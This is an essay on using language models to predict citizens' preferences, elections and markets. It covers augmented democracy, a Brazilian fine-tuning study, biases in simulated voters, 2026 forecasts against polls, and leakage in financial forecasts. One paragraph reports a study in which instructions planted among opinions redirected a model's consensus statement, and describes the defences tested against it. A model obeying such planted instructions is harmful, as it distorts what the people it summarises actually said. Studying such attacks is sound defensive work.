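Some researchers think prediction could give citizens more influence over their governments. They argue that elected representatives often misjudge what people want, that citizens can't vote on every decision, and that a model could estimate citizens' views issue by issue. A government with good estimates could bring its policies closer to what citizens want, whereas Zuboff describes companies using similar data to change people's behaviour in ways that suit the companies' customers.

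### What elections leave out

In 2018 and 2019, researchers asked 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland what percentage of the public supported various policies. In *Inaccurate Politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues compared more than 10,000 of these estimates with surveys. The politicians did better than chance but hardly better than ordinary citizens. They regularly got the majority view wrong, and they were just as inaccurate about their own party's voters.

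Part of the error may come from how researchers ask. Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026), in *Beyond the mean*, asked 788 Canadian local politicians to place their average constituent on a left-right scale and to draw how all their constituents were spread along it. Most politicians thought their constituents were more conservative than they were, but this bias was half as large in the drawings.

Even a well-informed representative wins office with a bundle of policies, and that bundle may contain policies that most voters oppose. Suppose five citizens choose between parties X and Y, which disagree on three issues. Two citizens agree with X on everything. The other three each agree with X on a different issue and with Y on the remaining two, so they vote for Y. Party Y wins by three votes to two, although on each issue three of the five citizens prefer X's position. Political scientists call this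 Ostrogorski's paradox.

If a country held a separate vote on each issue, few people would have time to study the hundreds of proposals. In 2018 César Hidalgo, now at the Toulouse School of Economics, proposed augmented democracy, in which software agents would do some of this work. Each citizen would train a personal agent, or digital twin, to estimate their position on proposals they had not considered, and the agent might eventually vote on their behalf. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) contrasts this with electing a single AI politician, which has had little success. An AI candidate for mayor of Tama, near Tokyo, received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022.

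A more modest use of the technology is to advise citizens, who still cast their own votes. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) found that a language model, given a German voter's views and priorities, was reasonably good at identifying a party that shared them. The advice helped most among people with little interest in politics or little formal education, whom existing voting-advice websites tend not to reach. But the model hardly ever recommended Die Linke or BSW, so some parties could lose votes if many people used an adviser of this kind.

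### The Brazilian experiment

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, tested part of Hidalgo's idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The work had five steps:

1. Researchers took 67 proposals from the candidates' programmes. Sixty came from Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on the left, Jair Bolsonaro on the right, or both. The other seven came from a third candidate, Ciro Gomes.
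2. Four days before the first round of voting, they opened a website, Brazucracia, that showed volunteers pairs of proposals without the candidates' names and asked which they preferred. The study used 8,719 choices by 267 people, or about 33 each out of 2,211 possible pairs.
3. For each choice, the researchers wrote a short text giving the volunteer's profile (such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning), the two proposals, and the one the volunteer picked. They also wrote a version with the proposals in reverse order, because the order can affect a language model's answer.
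4. They fine-tuned several language models on the texts from half of the volunteers. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a small set of examples, and here it adjusted about 12% of the parameters.
5. They gave the models the profiles of the other half, along with the pairs these people had seen, and counted how often each model picked the same proposal as the person.

The first version of the study, which Gudiño and colleagues released in May 2024, reported accuracies of 69% to 76% for four models. Random guessing would score 50%, and an older, smaller language model called BERT did no better. People are not perfectly consistent either. *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data* (2022), by Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues, who ran the website, found that Brazilian volunteers who saw the same pair twice made the same choice 89.2% of the time.

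The models in this test had no record of the choices of the people they were predicting, so the accuracy figures show how well a model can predict a stranger from a short profile. A personal agent trained on its owner's choices might do better, but the researchers measured only how that kind of information affected totals.

The journal version added two models and a comparison with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people always back the proposals of the candidate who shares their political leaning. A model that could not beat this rule would add little to what an election already reveals. The models beat it in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing volunteers chose proposals from Lula's programme, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. All three exceptions involved left-wing volunteers choosing a Bolsonaro proposal. An agent would need to predict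 this sort of choice to represent people who disagree with their own side.

When both proposals in a pair came from the same candidate, the models were right 65% to 77% of the time. This is better evidence that they learned more than party loyalty, because the bundle rule doesn't predict which of the two a person would prefer.

### From individual choices to a group's priorities

Gudiño and colleagues also tested whether the models could help estimate what all 267 volunteers wanted from the answers of a few. They measured each proposal's popularity by its win rate:

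win rate = times volunteers chose the proposal / times it appeared in a pair

Win rates from a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, matched those of the whole group with an R² of only about 0.3. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on those 13 people and added its predictions for about 50 others, which raised the R² to about 0.75. With a random 25% of the volunteers, the predictions raised the R² by only 0.07 to 0.10. The paper's first version found that predictions helped when the sample contained less than 30% to 40% of the volunteers. Gudiño-Rosero's dissertation, the latest version, puts the limit at 30%. It uses the same six models, all from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may do better.

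These results have limited use for a government. The researchers calculated R² as a squared correlation, so a model that doubled every difference in popularity could still score 1. A win rate also measures priority rather than approval, so a proposal that nearly everyone supports can still lose to more urgent ones. And people may want policies that a government can't afford together. The Brazilian list included both a universal minimum income and an end to income tax for workers earning up to five times the minimum wage.

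Issue-by-issue data can also show where a population is divided. Navarrete and colleagues measured the divisiveness of a proposal as its win rate in one group minus its win rate among everyone else. Health policies aimed at women, LGBTQIA+ people, disabled people and other vulnerable groups ranked near the middle overall, at 31st out of 67, but their win rate was 58.4% on the left and 20.7% on the right. Navarrete and colleagues suggest that opposing groups could use such information to bargain, with each accepting proposals that matter little to it but a great deal to the other.

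### Whom the predictions represent

The volunteers were mostly left-wing, highly educated and from large urban areas, and 61% were men. Navarrete and colleagues call them "clearly not a representative sample", and Gudiño and colleagues made no estimate for Brazil as a whole. The gain from 0.3 to 0.75 is therefore in predicting other volunteers on the same website. If a government used such a model to estimate the whole country's views, the estimates could have a large shared error.

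All six models were also more accurate for liberal volunteers than for conservatives and centrists, and for volunteers with a college education than for those without. This was true even after the researchers retrained the models on equal numbers from each group, so the shortage of conservatives among the volunteers can't be the whole explanation. Some models changed their answers in more than 30% of cases when the researchers reversed the order of the proposals.

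Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, looked for ways to correct such biases. They used the profiles of about 10,900 Americans who had told an academic survey how they voted for president in 2012, 2016 or 2020. Each profile gave the person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, predicted each person's vote from the profile. All three elections were over before the models existed, so the study tested representation rather than forecasting.

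For 2020, both models matched about 85% of individual votes and missed the overall Democratic share by 3.1 and 1.4 points. But both overstated the Democratic share among Native Americans by about 14 points, though the survey included only 89 of them. Claude also understated the Democratic share among men by 10.6 points and overstated it among women by 3.5, which made the gap between men and women more than three times its real size. Repeating the question did not help, because Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of people.

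Leaving information out of the profiles sometimes helped. The table gives the largest error, in percentage points, for any group defined by the missing information.

| Left out of the 2020 profiles | Claude, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 12.4 → 18.5 | 13.6 → 12.4 |
| Gender | 10.7 → 6.2 | 4.9 → 3.8 |
| Education | 10.9 → 3.9 | 6.3 → 7.2 |

Leaving out gender made the models exaggerate the difference between men and women less. Leaving out race made Claude understate the Democratic share among Black voters by 18.5 points, when its earlier estimate had been within one point. Llama's largest error for any racial group fell slightly, but its average error across racial groups rose by 41%. Leaving out education made no significant difference to Llama. None of these omissions significantly reduced the accuracy of individual predictions, so a developer who checked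 only that accuracy would miss their effects on the group estimates.

Telling a model to be fair could make its predictions less accurate. When Qi and colleagues instructed Claude to avoid under-representing the voting preferences of each person's racial or ethnic community, its error for Native Americans in 2020 rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points. They also altered Llama's internal calculations directly, which shifted its predictions for every racial group towards the Democrats, including groups whose Democratic share it already overstated.

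A well-chosen voting rule can reduce the damage from scattered errors in predicted votes, but it can't be relied on to remove an error that many of the predictions share. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2026), in *Generative AI voting*, found that simulated voters matched real ones better on the group's decision than on individual ballots, especially under rules designed to divide a budget fairly among voters. Accuracy fell on ballots with many options, and an ordinary machine learning model outperformed all six language models tested.

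Nobody has yet found a correction that works for every model and group, so developers have to test each correction against the answers of real people, including enough people from small groups. This limits the savings from using a model, because its errors are hardest to check for the groups that surveys struggle to reach. Simulated respondents also need to be tested more widely, since a correction that works for past American elections may fail elsewhere.

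### When governments might use predicted preferences

Public institutions are already trying such predictions. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) describes attempts to model how rural voters might react to climate laws and how neighbourhoods might respond to new zoning rules.

In *AI preference prediction and policy making*, Lim and Savulescu (2026) distinguish between using a prediction as evidence of what people want and making it part of the decision procedure. They also distinguish predictions about groups from predictions about individuals, and predicted preferences from inferences about people's values. They propose that policymakers use AI to look for likely objections to a policy, check their own beliefs about whether people would accept it, and help justify it. They consider the common worries about these uses legitimate but think policymakers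 can reduce or avoid them.

The first of these uses is the easiest to defend. A ministry planning a road charge could ask a model which groups might object, and then consult them. The consultation would probably reveal any errors in the prediction. If the ministry skipped the consultation because the model predicted broad support, an error might go unnoticed until the charge was in force. Justifying a policy by its predicted support is riskier still, because the government would be citing opinions that nobody had expressed. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* warns that opinion research could lose its connection to real people if AI answers replaced theirs. Better accuracy would not settle whether a predicted preference can authorise a decision at all.

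Designers also have to decide what a model should predict. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) contrasts a delegate, which reproduces the preferences a person has expressed, with a trustee, which reasons about the person's broader interests. A citizen can check a delegate by comparing its answer with their own, but this doesn't work for a trustee, which may be meant to disagree with them. Whoever builds a trustee also has more room to substitute their own view of what is good for people.

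Gudiño-Rosero thinks current language models are not ready for full augmented democracy. He worries that people who trust their agents may stop learning about the issues, and that an authoritarian government could use the agents' data to monitor or manipulate citizens. He proposes giving citizens control of the models, code and data behind their agents, and collecting as little personal information as possible.

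He proposes modelling politicians from public records instead. He and his colleagues used Swiss parliamentary records from 2003 to 2023 to build agents representing individual lawmakers, then had agents from the same party deliberate. The resulting statements often covered more of the range of opinion within the party than its official communications did, though mainly for parties of the left and centre.

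Such systems also give attackers a new target. In another experiment, Gudiño-Rosero had a small language model turn British participants' opinions into a consensus statement, then inserted instructions to the model among the opinions. This changed the statement's position in 57.9% of cases. His defences reduced the figure to 20.2%, but also changed about 15% of statements when there was no attack.

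### The questions on which the three views part

The three views disagree about the answers to five questions, or about how much the answers matter:

1. **Accuracy: how well can AI predict what a population will do or wants?** People who hope to use predicted preferences in government need the most accuracy, because they need to be right about minorities as well as the total. Sceptics expect some forecasts to stay poor however much data there is.
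2. **Movement: how far can AI change what people do?** Those who fear steering think small changes are enough, while many political scientists expect little net effect. If people are easy to move, predicted preferences become less useful as a guide for governments, because a model may learn opinions that someone else has recently planted.
3. **Scale: how large must a population be before prediction or steering works, and at what granularity?** A town council or a small minority may offer too few people for individual luck to average out, or for a trial to detect a small effect.
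4. **Ownership: who controls the data, the models and the means of reaching people?** Zuboff fears concentrated private power, while Hidalgo's group hopes that citizens will be able to choose and control their own agents.
5. **Legitimacy: does a collective decision still bind those who disagree if someone steered the voters, or if a model supplied their preferences?** Measurements of accuracy and influence can inform the answer, but it also depends on what self-government requires.

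## How accurately AI predicts elections and public opinion

The clearest way to test whether a language model can replace a poll is to have it predict an election before anyone votes. The survey company Verasight did this for 14 US Senate races in 2026. *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that the company's simulated voters were less accurate than polling averages from the same day. Most researchers have instead tested their models on past elections. Their results often look better, but some of the models' training data may have included the outcomes.

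### How researchers build a simulated electorate

Researchers start with a population frame, which describes everyone the simulation should represent. It may be a table of how many people of each age, sex, race and education level live in each state, or a large set of individual census records. They draw profiles from the frame, ask a language model how a person with each profile would answer, and add up the answers.

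Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, describe how they built a system of this kind, Theseus, for Verasight:

1. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from the records of the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Each record supplied a person's age, sex, race, education, income and local area.
2. They added facts about the area, including its typical income, its racial make-up and how it voted for president in 2020.
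3. The government survey does not ask about politics, so they estimated each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits. They did this with statistical models fitted to Verasight's interviews with about 15,000 people.
4. They gave each profile to the language model GPT-5.4 and asked for the probability of every possible answer to 16 questions. For one profile, the model might put the chance of approving of Donald Trump's presidency at 65%, the chance of disapproving at 30% and the chance of answering "don't know" at 5%.
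5. They gave some profiles more weight than others, so that the sample matched the population in its demographics and politics, and then averaged the probabilities.

To simulate an election, researchers also have to estimate who will vote. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, simulated the 2021 Czech parliamentary election. They asked for the probability that each person voted, and for the probability that the person chose each party if they did vote. They then calculated

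party's vote share = sum of [P(votes) × P(party, if votes)] / sum of P(votes)

A person with an 80% chance of voting, and a 50% chance of choosing a certain party if they vote, counts as 0.8 of a vote in total and 0.4 of a vote for that party.

As in opinion polls, weighting can correct the mix of people but not errors within a group. Simulated electorates also depend on ordinary surveys. Morris and colleagues estimate that the 15,000 interviews for their third step would cost $65,000 to $70,000.

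### Why tests on past elections can mislead

Neruda and colleagues took their profiles from a survey of 3,880 Czechs. Each profile contained ten facts, such as the person's age, education, district, income and interest in politics. The best models missed the parties' vote shares by an average of about 2.5 percentage points, comparable to the last polls before the election. But when the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for the election result without any profiles, it missed by an average of only 0.5 points, evidently because its training data included the result.

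A simulation can therefore produce accurate totals even if the model has learned little about how different people vote, because the memorized result may affect its answer for every profile. Neruda and colleagues present their simulation as a way to study which kinds of people the model associates with which parties, not as a forecast. The simulated votes reproduced the two main blocs in Czech politics, but the model may have learned about those blocs from news coverage of the same election.

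A model released before an election can't have memorized the result, but researchers who write up the simulation afterwards still have the benefit of hindsight. *FlockVote* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) used a model from April 2024 to simulate 1,000 voters in each of the seven swing states in that year's presidential election. The simulation picked the right winner in six states and wrongly gave Nevada to Kamala Harris by 0.17 points. Because the paper appeared after the election, readers can't tell whether the researchers would have chosen the same model and voter profiles beforehand. The six correct calls are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Trump won all seven states, and anyone who expected him to do slightly better than the polls everywhere would probably have got most or all of them right.

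Most American states are easy to predict. The GPT-4o-mini simulation that overstated Harris's share in 2024 still picked the winner in 46 of 51 contests (the 50 states and Washington, DC). Assuming that every state would vote as it had in 2020 would have given the right winner in 45. *General Decision Models* reports that a newer model, SII-Decision-27B, got 47 right, but its errors in the vote shares were about twice as large as those of GPT-4o-mini. In all four contests it got wrong, it predicted that Harris would win, but Trump did. The model also dates from 2026, so its training data may have included the results.

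Results from South Korea show even more clearly that counting correct winners can be a poor measure of accuracy. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (Kang, 2026) simulated six elections held between 2017 and 2025, using 5,000 voters drawn from census records. The main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, picked the winner in all three presidential elections but in neither of the two parliamentary ones. Its best result was for the 2022 presidential election, where its average error in the candidates' shares was 2.1 points, larger than the winner's 0.73-point margin.

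The model's worst forecast was for 2017, although it still counts as correct because the model picked the winner, Moon Jae-in. It gave Moon 71% of the vote when he received 41%, and Ahn Cheol-soo less than 1% when he received 21%. When Kang rewrote the description of the campaign given to the simulated voters, Ahn's share rose to 18.8%. But Kang already knew that Ahn had been a serious candidate, and a forecaster would have to choose the description before the vote.

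The failures in parliamentary elections may have occurred because the simulated voters chose between party labels rather than named local candidates. This can't be the whole explanation, because two other models predicted both parliamentary elections correctly with the same method. One of them, the Korean model EXAONE, was right in five of the six elections, missing only the 2025 presidential election, which the main model got right. These results alone are not enough to tell which model to trust in the next election.

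Kang also compared the full method with simply telling the model to pretend to be a Korean voter with a given profile. In ten runs with two models, the average error in the candidates' or parties' shares was 36.8 points with the simple instruction and 7.1 points with the full method. Both methods produced seven correct winners out of ten.

### The 2026 Senate races

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in finding that simulated people do worse. But its Senate test avoided the main weakness of tests on past elections, because Verasight finalized its forecasts five weeks before election day.

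For each of 14 competitive races, Verasight drew 1,000 profiles from a frame with 21 million combinations of characteristics. It had adjusted the frame to match the 2024 election results and the Pew Research Center's 2026 estimates of how many Americans identify with each party. GPT-6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model, then estimated how likely a person with each profile was to vote for each candidate. Verasight compared the simulated margins and the polling averages from the same day with the votes counted by 5 November.

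| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Error with the average lean removed (points) | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Correct winners, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The margin is the gap between two candidates, so an 8.3-point error in the margin means an error of about 4 points in each candidate's share. The difference of one correct winner means little, because a single close race could have reversed it.

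Both methods underestimated the Democrats, and this bias explains much of the difference in their accuracy. The third row shows the error that remains without it, calculated by subtracting the square of the bias from the square of the total error and taking the square root (for the simulation, √(8.3² − 5.7²) ≈ 6.0). The polls would still have been more accurate, but by 0.9 points instead of 1.9.

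The simulation may have leaned towards the Republicans because its simulated population matched the 2024 electorate, which elected Trump. Its errors were largest among young people, independents who lean towards neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. These voters have no strong party attachment, which makes their votes harder to predict than those of loyal partisans. The simulation got the direction of most differences between social groups right but understated their size. Its group results had a correlation of 0.79 with those from CNN's survey of voters.

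### The 2026 House vote

Researchers at the University of Amsterdam and the University of Oxford simulated the national vote for the House of Representatives in the same elections. Their simulated voters gave the Democrats a lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polls. CNN's average of polls put the lead at 9 points on 28 October, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Heading for a Wave Election in the House* (2026). Political Wire's *Democrats' National Lead Keeps Growing* (2026) reports that by 2 December the Democrats led the vote count by 14.2 points.

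| Forecast | Democratic lead (points) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam and Oxford simulation | 18.7 | 4.5 too high |
| Polls used for comparison | 8.7 | 5.5 too low |
| CNN polling average | 9 | 5.2 too low |

The simulation was one point closer to the result than the polls it was compared with. This is respectable, but it is only one national total, whereas Verasight had 14 races. A simulation that regularly overstated the Democrats would look accurate in any year when the polls understated them, and simulations of the 2024 election did overstate Harris's share. Verasight's simulation erred in the opposite direction in 2026, so forecasters can't correct simulations by subtracting a fixed amount from the Democratic share.

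The lead also grew during the count. On 10 November it was 13.5 points, already the largest for either party since 1974, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote* (2026). If the Senate count moved the same way after 5 November, both the polls and the simulated voters leaned slightly further towards the Republicans than Verasight's figures show.

Experts at the Cook Political Report, who rate House races one by one, also underestimated the Democrats. On 30 October they projected that the party would gain 12 to 25 seats. Political Wire's *A Dozen More House Races Move Toward Democrats* (2026) quotes Cook's calculation that the Democrats would have 240 seats if they won every race in which they were favoured and all 18 toss-ups. They won at least 258, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). Cook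 had warned that they could also win some Republican-leaning seats if Republican support collapsed.

Forecasters can also use what political scientists call the fundamentals, such as the state of the economy, the president's popularity and which party holds the White House. Brookings' *Democrats on track to outperform 2026 House forecasts* took this kind of approach when Democrats led the polls by only about 6 points. It argued that race-by-race forecasters were giving too little weight to national trends, and that voters tend to move towards the party out of power during a midterm campaign. It predicted that Democrats would win nearly all of the three or four dozen competitive districts. The essay was right that the forecasts were too low, but one good prediction doesn't show that fundamentals usually beat polls.

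Forecasters can also simulate elections without a language model. Caltech's *Elections Are More Predictable than They Look* (2026) describes a statistical model, developed with the social scientist Jonathan Katz, that can generate whole congressional elections with the patterns found in real results. Language models need to be compared with methods like this one, as well as with polls, to see whether their extra complexity is justified.

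Prediction markets are harder to compare with simulated electorates, because they usually give a probability of winning rather than a margin. Traders on sites such as Kalshi and Polymarket buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 when the Democrats win the House sells for 90 cents, the price implies that they have about a 90% chance. Some pollsters also give probabilities. Focaldata's *US midterm elections 2026*, a final forecast based on about 30,000 interviews, gave the Democrats a 99% chance of winning the House and a 67% chance of winning the Senate.

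One election can't show whether such probabilities are accurate. Because the Democrats won the House, Focaldata's 99% would score better than a market forecast of 80%, even if 80% had been the right estimate. To test a forecaster properly, researchers would need to collect many predictions of about 67% and check whether about two thirds came true.

Markets and AI forecasts may also depend on the same polls. *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (2026) describes an informal test in which the commentator David Wheeler asked ten chatbots to predict the midterms after reading the polls, the betting markets and his own model. All ten predicted that the Democrats would win both chambers. Without the polls, six of them predicted that the Republicans would keep the Senate, so the ten matching forecasts were not independent evidence.

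### Opinions on particular issues

Simulated respondents are most accurate on questions where party loyalty largely determines the answer. Theseus came within 1.8 points of Verasight's real surveys on which party people would vote for in the House election, and within 2.1 points on whether they approved of Trump. Both errors were close to the ordinary sampling error of a poll of 1,000 people, which Morris and colleagues measured by repeatedly drawing 1,000 respondents from their real data. A person's party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95% of the variation in answers to both questions.

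The average error across all 16 questions was 6.6 points. The error was 12.8 points on a question about whether people had heard of recent events in Venezuela, where the United States had taken military action after the model's training ended. It was 11 points on a question about the federal budget and 10.1 points on whether people would vote for a third-party candidate for Congress.

Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7, as one would expect if the simulated people shared most of that error. Zhou and colleagues' estimates for Pennsylvania also hardly changed once they had about 300 simulated voters.

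More information and newer models did not reliably help either. In an earlier experiment, Verasight gave GPT-5 people's turnout records and their views on Trump's tariffs. Its predictions of the House vote improved, but its predictions of Trump's approval got worse. In another, GPT-5.2 answered 52 questions, mostly about health care, education, technology and other subjects outside politics. Its estimates of the share of people choosing each answer were off by an average of 14.5 percentage points.

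Two changes made Theseus more accurate. Telling the model to reason about each person's politics and background before answering cut the average error from about 8 points to 6.7. The researchers also had a model research each topic and estimate the national split directly, then moved the simulated answers halfway towards that estimate. This helped most with recent events. But the adjusted result depends partly on what the model can find about public opinion, including published polls, so it isn't an independent substitute for those polls.

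Accurate totals can also hide large errors for groups within the population. Theseus missed by an average of 13.8 points among Democrats, 11.7 among Republicans and 10.4 among independents, well above its error for the whole population. It predicted that supporters of each party were more evenly split than they were, and these errors partly cancelled out in the national figures. In Verasight's first experiment, which used a much simpler method and an older model, the national estimate of Trump's approval was off by only about four points. But estimates of opinion among Black and Hispanic respondents were off by about 15 points on average, and errors for some small groups reached 30 points.

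A digital twin, built from data about one real person, should in principle predict that person's answers better than a profile with a few demographic facts. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes an encouraging early test with more than 2,000 people who had answered over 500 questions. Their twins matched 72% of their answers to questions that the researchers had held back. That was 88% as accurate as the people themselves, who didn't always repeat their answers when asked again. But the paper warns that such evidence comes from a narrow set of known surveys and experiments, which the models may have seen in training.

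The Pew Research Center tested digital twins against its own surveys in September 2026. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith et al., 2026) found that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion*, a chapter of the same study, found that the twins also made some opinions look almost universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. Pew, like Verasight, is known for surveying real people, but it is a non-profit and does not depend on selling surveys to clients.

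Pew's finding that simulated respondents exaggerate group differences seems to conflict with Verasight's finding that they understate them. The discrepancy may come partly from how researchers ask the model for answers. If 60% of a group holds an opinion and the model gives the most likely answer for each member, the whole group may appear to agree. If the model gives cautious probabilities instead, groups that disagree may look alike. This doesn't explain Kang's results, though. Each simulated voter chose a single candidate, yet the best simulations of the 2022 presidential election showed a gap of only 6 to 7 points between men and women in their twenties, compared with 25 points in an exit poll.

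### What simulation adds to existing forecasts

A simulation that is no more accurate than the polls can still improve a forecast if its errors differ from theirs. In the House election, the polls were too low for the Democrats and the Amsterdam and Oxford simulation was too high. The average of the two was 13.7 points, half a point from the count. In the Senate races, both methods leaned towards the Republicans, so their average would have leaned by about 4.8 points, compared with 3.8 for the polls alone. Forecasters would need results from many more elections to know which case is typical.

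Simulation's most obvious advantage is its price. Kang puts the computing cost of simulating 5,000 Korean voters at about 25 cents, compared with roughly $50,000 for a national telephone poll, but notes that the two aren't interchangeable. Pollsters can use simulations to try out many versions of a question before paying for interviews, or to look for groups that might react unusually. These uses are relatively safe because pollsters can still correct the simulation with real answers.

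Simulations are much riskier to use where no good survey exists. Language models handle questions about party support best, but pollsters already ask those constantly, so another estimate adds little. Models do worst on new issues, small groups and people without firm party loyalties, where forecasters most need more information. Morris and colleagues suggest that further training on survey data might reduce the errors. For a new issue, though, someone would first have to survey real people, which would remove much of the reason for simulating them.

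These weaknesses matter most for governments that hope to use predicted preferences, because new policies often raise unfamiliar issues and the predictions need to be accurate for minorities too. The American results give little reason to trust a model to predict how the whole country would answer a new question.

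## How accurately machine learning predicts markets, consumption and migration

Forecasters get far more practice with share prices, shop sales and asylum applications than with elections, because new results arrive every day or every week. In these fields, they usually compare a model with a baseline, a simple forecast such as assuming that next month's figure will equal this month's. The size of a model's error can be misleading without this comparison, since a model that misses by 5% adds little if the baseline also misses by 5%. Small improvements can still matter. In share trading, a model that explains less than 1% of the variation in returns can be very profitable.

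### Share prices

The best-known study of machine learning and share prices is *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), by Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu. They collected 60 years of data on nearly 30,000 American stocks, ending in 2016, with more than 900 possible predictors of each stock's return over the following month, including the company's size, its recent price movements and how easily investors could trade its shares. For the last 30 years of the data, they made each prediction with a model fitted only to earlier years. Their best neural network had an R² of 0.40%, meaning that its total squared error was 0.40% lower than that of a baseline which assumes every stock will earn the same as safe government debt. Ordinary linear regression with all the predictors did much worse than the baseline, because it fitted chance patterns that did not recur.

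The network's R² rose to 1.8% for the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. Combining many stocks averages out the luck of individual companies, much as combining many voters averages out individual differences, but news that affects every company still moves the index.

An R² of 0.40% can earn money because an investor can make many bets at once. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.063 (the square root of 0.004) between forecasts and returns. If both roughly follow a bell curve, the chance that a forecast gets the direction right is

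1/2 + arcsin(0.063)/π ≈ 52%

A single bet at those odds is hardly better than a coin toss, but an investor who makes 1,000 independent bets of the same size can expect to win about 520 and has roughly a 90% chance of coming out ahead. Real returns are not independent, since a recession pulls most shares down together. Investors can remove much of this shared risk by buying the stocks with the highest forecasts and betting against those with the lowest, so that when the whole market moves, gains on one side largely offset losses on the other. Gu, Kelly and Xiu simulated this strategy and found a Sharpe ratio of 1.35, compared with 0.51 for holding the S&P 500. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by how much returns fluctuate.

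The profit on each bet is small, though. If a typical bet wins or loses 5%, an investor who is right 52% of the time gains an average of 0.2% per bet, and a trading cost of 0.2% would cancel that gain. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which a strategy that used ChatGPT to read headlines became unprofitable at the same cost.

A pattern also tends to fade once people know about it. Investors who know the pattern buy early, as traders do when they believe a forecast of higher wheat prices. This pushes the price up at once and leaves less of the rise for later buyers. Investors stop when the remaining gain no longer covers their costs and risk, so the pattern may shrink without disappearing. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff followed 97 patterns that academics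 had reported. Returns were 26% lower between the end of each study's data and its publication than in the period originally studied, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treated the 26% as an upper limit on how much of each pattern had been a statistical fluke, and attributed the further fall to investors learning about the patterns from the research.

Language models can look for patterns in news as well as numbers, but tests on old news have the same weakness as tests on past elections, which is that the training data may include the outcome. This problem is called leakage. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a July 2020 headline about a government loan to Kodak. If a model was trained after that date, its training data probably includes both the announcement and the next day's reports that the share price had surged. Researchers can check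 for leakage by giving a model no news and asking it whether a company's share price rose on a certain date.

One remedy is to train a separate model for each year, using only text published by the end of that year. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) did this for every year from 2013 to 2024. They used each model to process the following year's articles from the Dow Jones news service, covering 2014 to May 2020. They removed whatever known facts about each company could already explain, then built portfolios from what remained. These had Sharpe ratios of about 1.0 to 1.5, compared with roughly 0.7 for a smaller model trained the same way. A model trained on text from the whole period did no better overall, so leakage can't explain the result.

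*DatedGPT* (2026) tested similar models on 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024. When the larger of Kelly's models rated a headline one standard deviation more favourably, the stock's next-day return was about 0.3 percentage points higher. Of two ordinary models whose training data could have included the outcomes, one did slightly better and the other slightly worse.

Models that forecast from past returns alone can also beat a baseline. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small models that had learned general patterns from large collections of financial data. One of them, trained only on data from before each forecast, predicted the American market's return with a mean squared error 3.45% lower than that of the historical average at one month and 15.12% lower at six months. Versions trained on later data forecast worse in 18 of 20 American comparisons.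 Leakage of later data into training therefore does not inflate accuracy by a predictable amount that researchers could subtract from a test result.

A leak-free test on old data shows that the news contained useful information, but not that anyone could have profited from it. Nobody had a language model this good in 2014, and Kelly and colleagues calculated returns before trading costs. Investors now have such models, so the patterns may have faded.

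Dehkordi and colleagues tested whether a trader could still profit in 2026. They recorded their hypotheses before analysing any data, chose their methods using results from 2025, and kept the outcomes for January to July 2026 locked until they had fixed the analysis. Their models processed news about S&P 500 companies up to 9:15 a.m., shortly before the market opened, with the companies' names removed. The researchers measured how closely each model's ranking of the companies matched their ranking by actual price move, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

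A model the researchers trained for the purpose scored 0.055 and 0.065 in two quarters of 2025, but only 0.020 in 2026, too low to rule out chance. Three commercial models scored about 0.075 for the price move between the previous day's close and the morning's opening. They scored almost exactly zero for the rest of the day, the part of the move that someone trading at the opening could have profited from. No strategy the researchers specified in advance was profitable once they allowed for costs and for the number of strategies they tried. Some trading rules they picked from the 2025 data had Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8 that year but failed in 2026.

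The commercial models could often identify the companies even with the names removed. Given four companies from the same industry, they picked the right one 62% to 74% of the time, against a baseline of 28%. These models came out in October 2026, so their training data may have included the outcomes. If anything, this possible advantage makes their failure to predict prices after the opening more striking.

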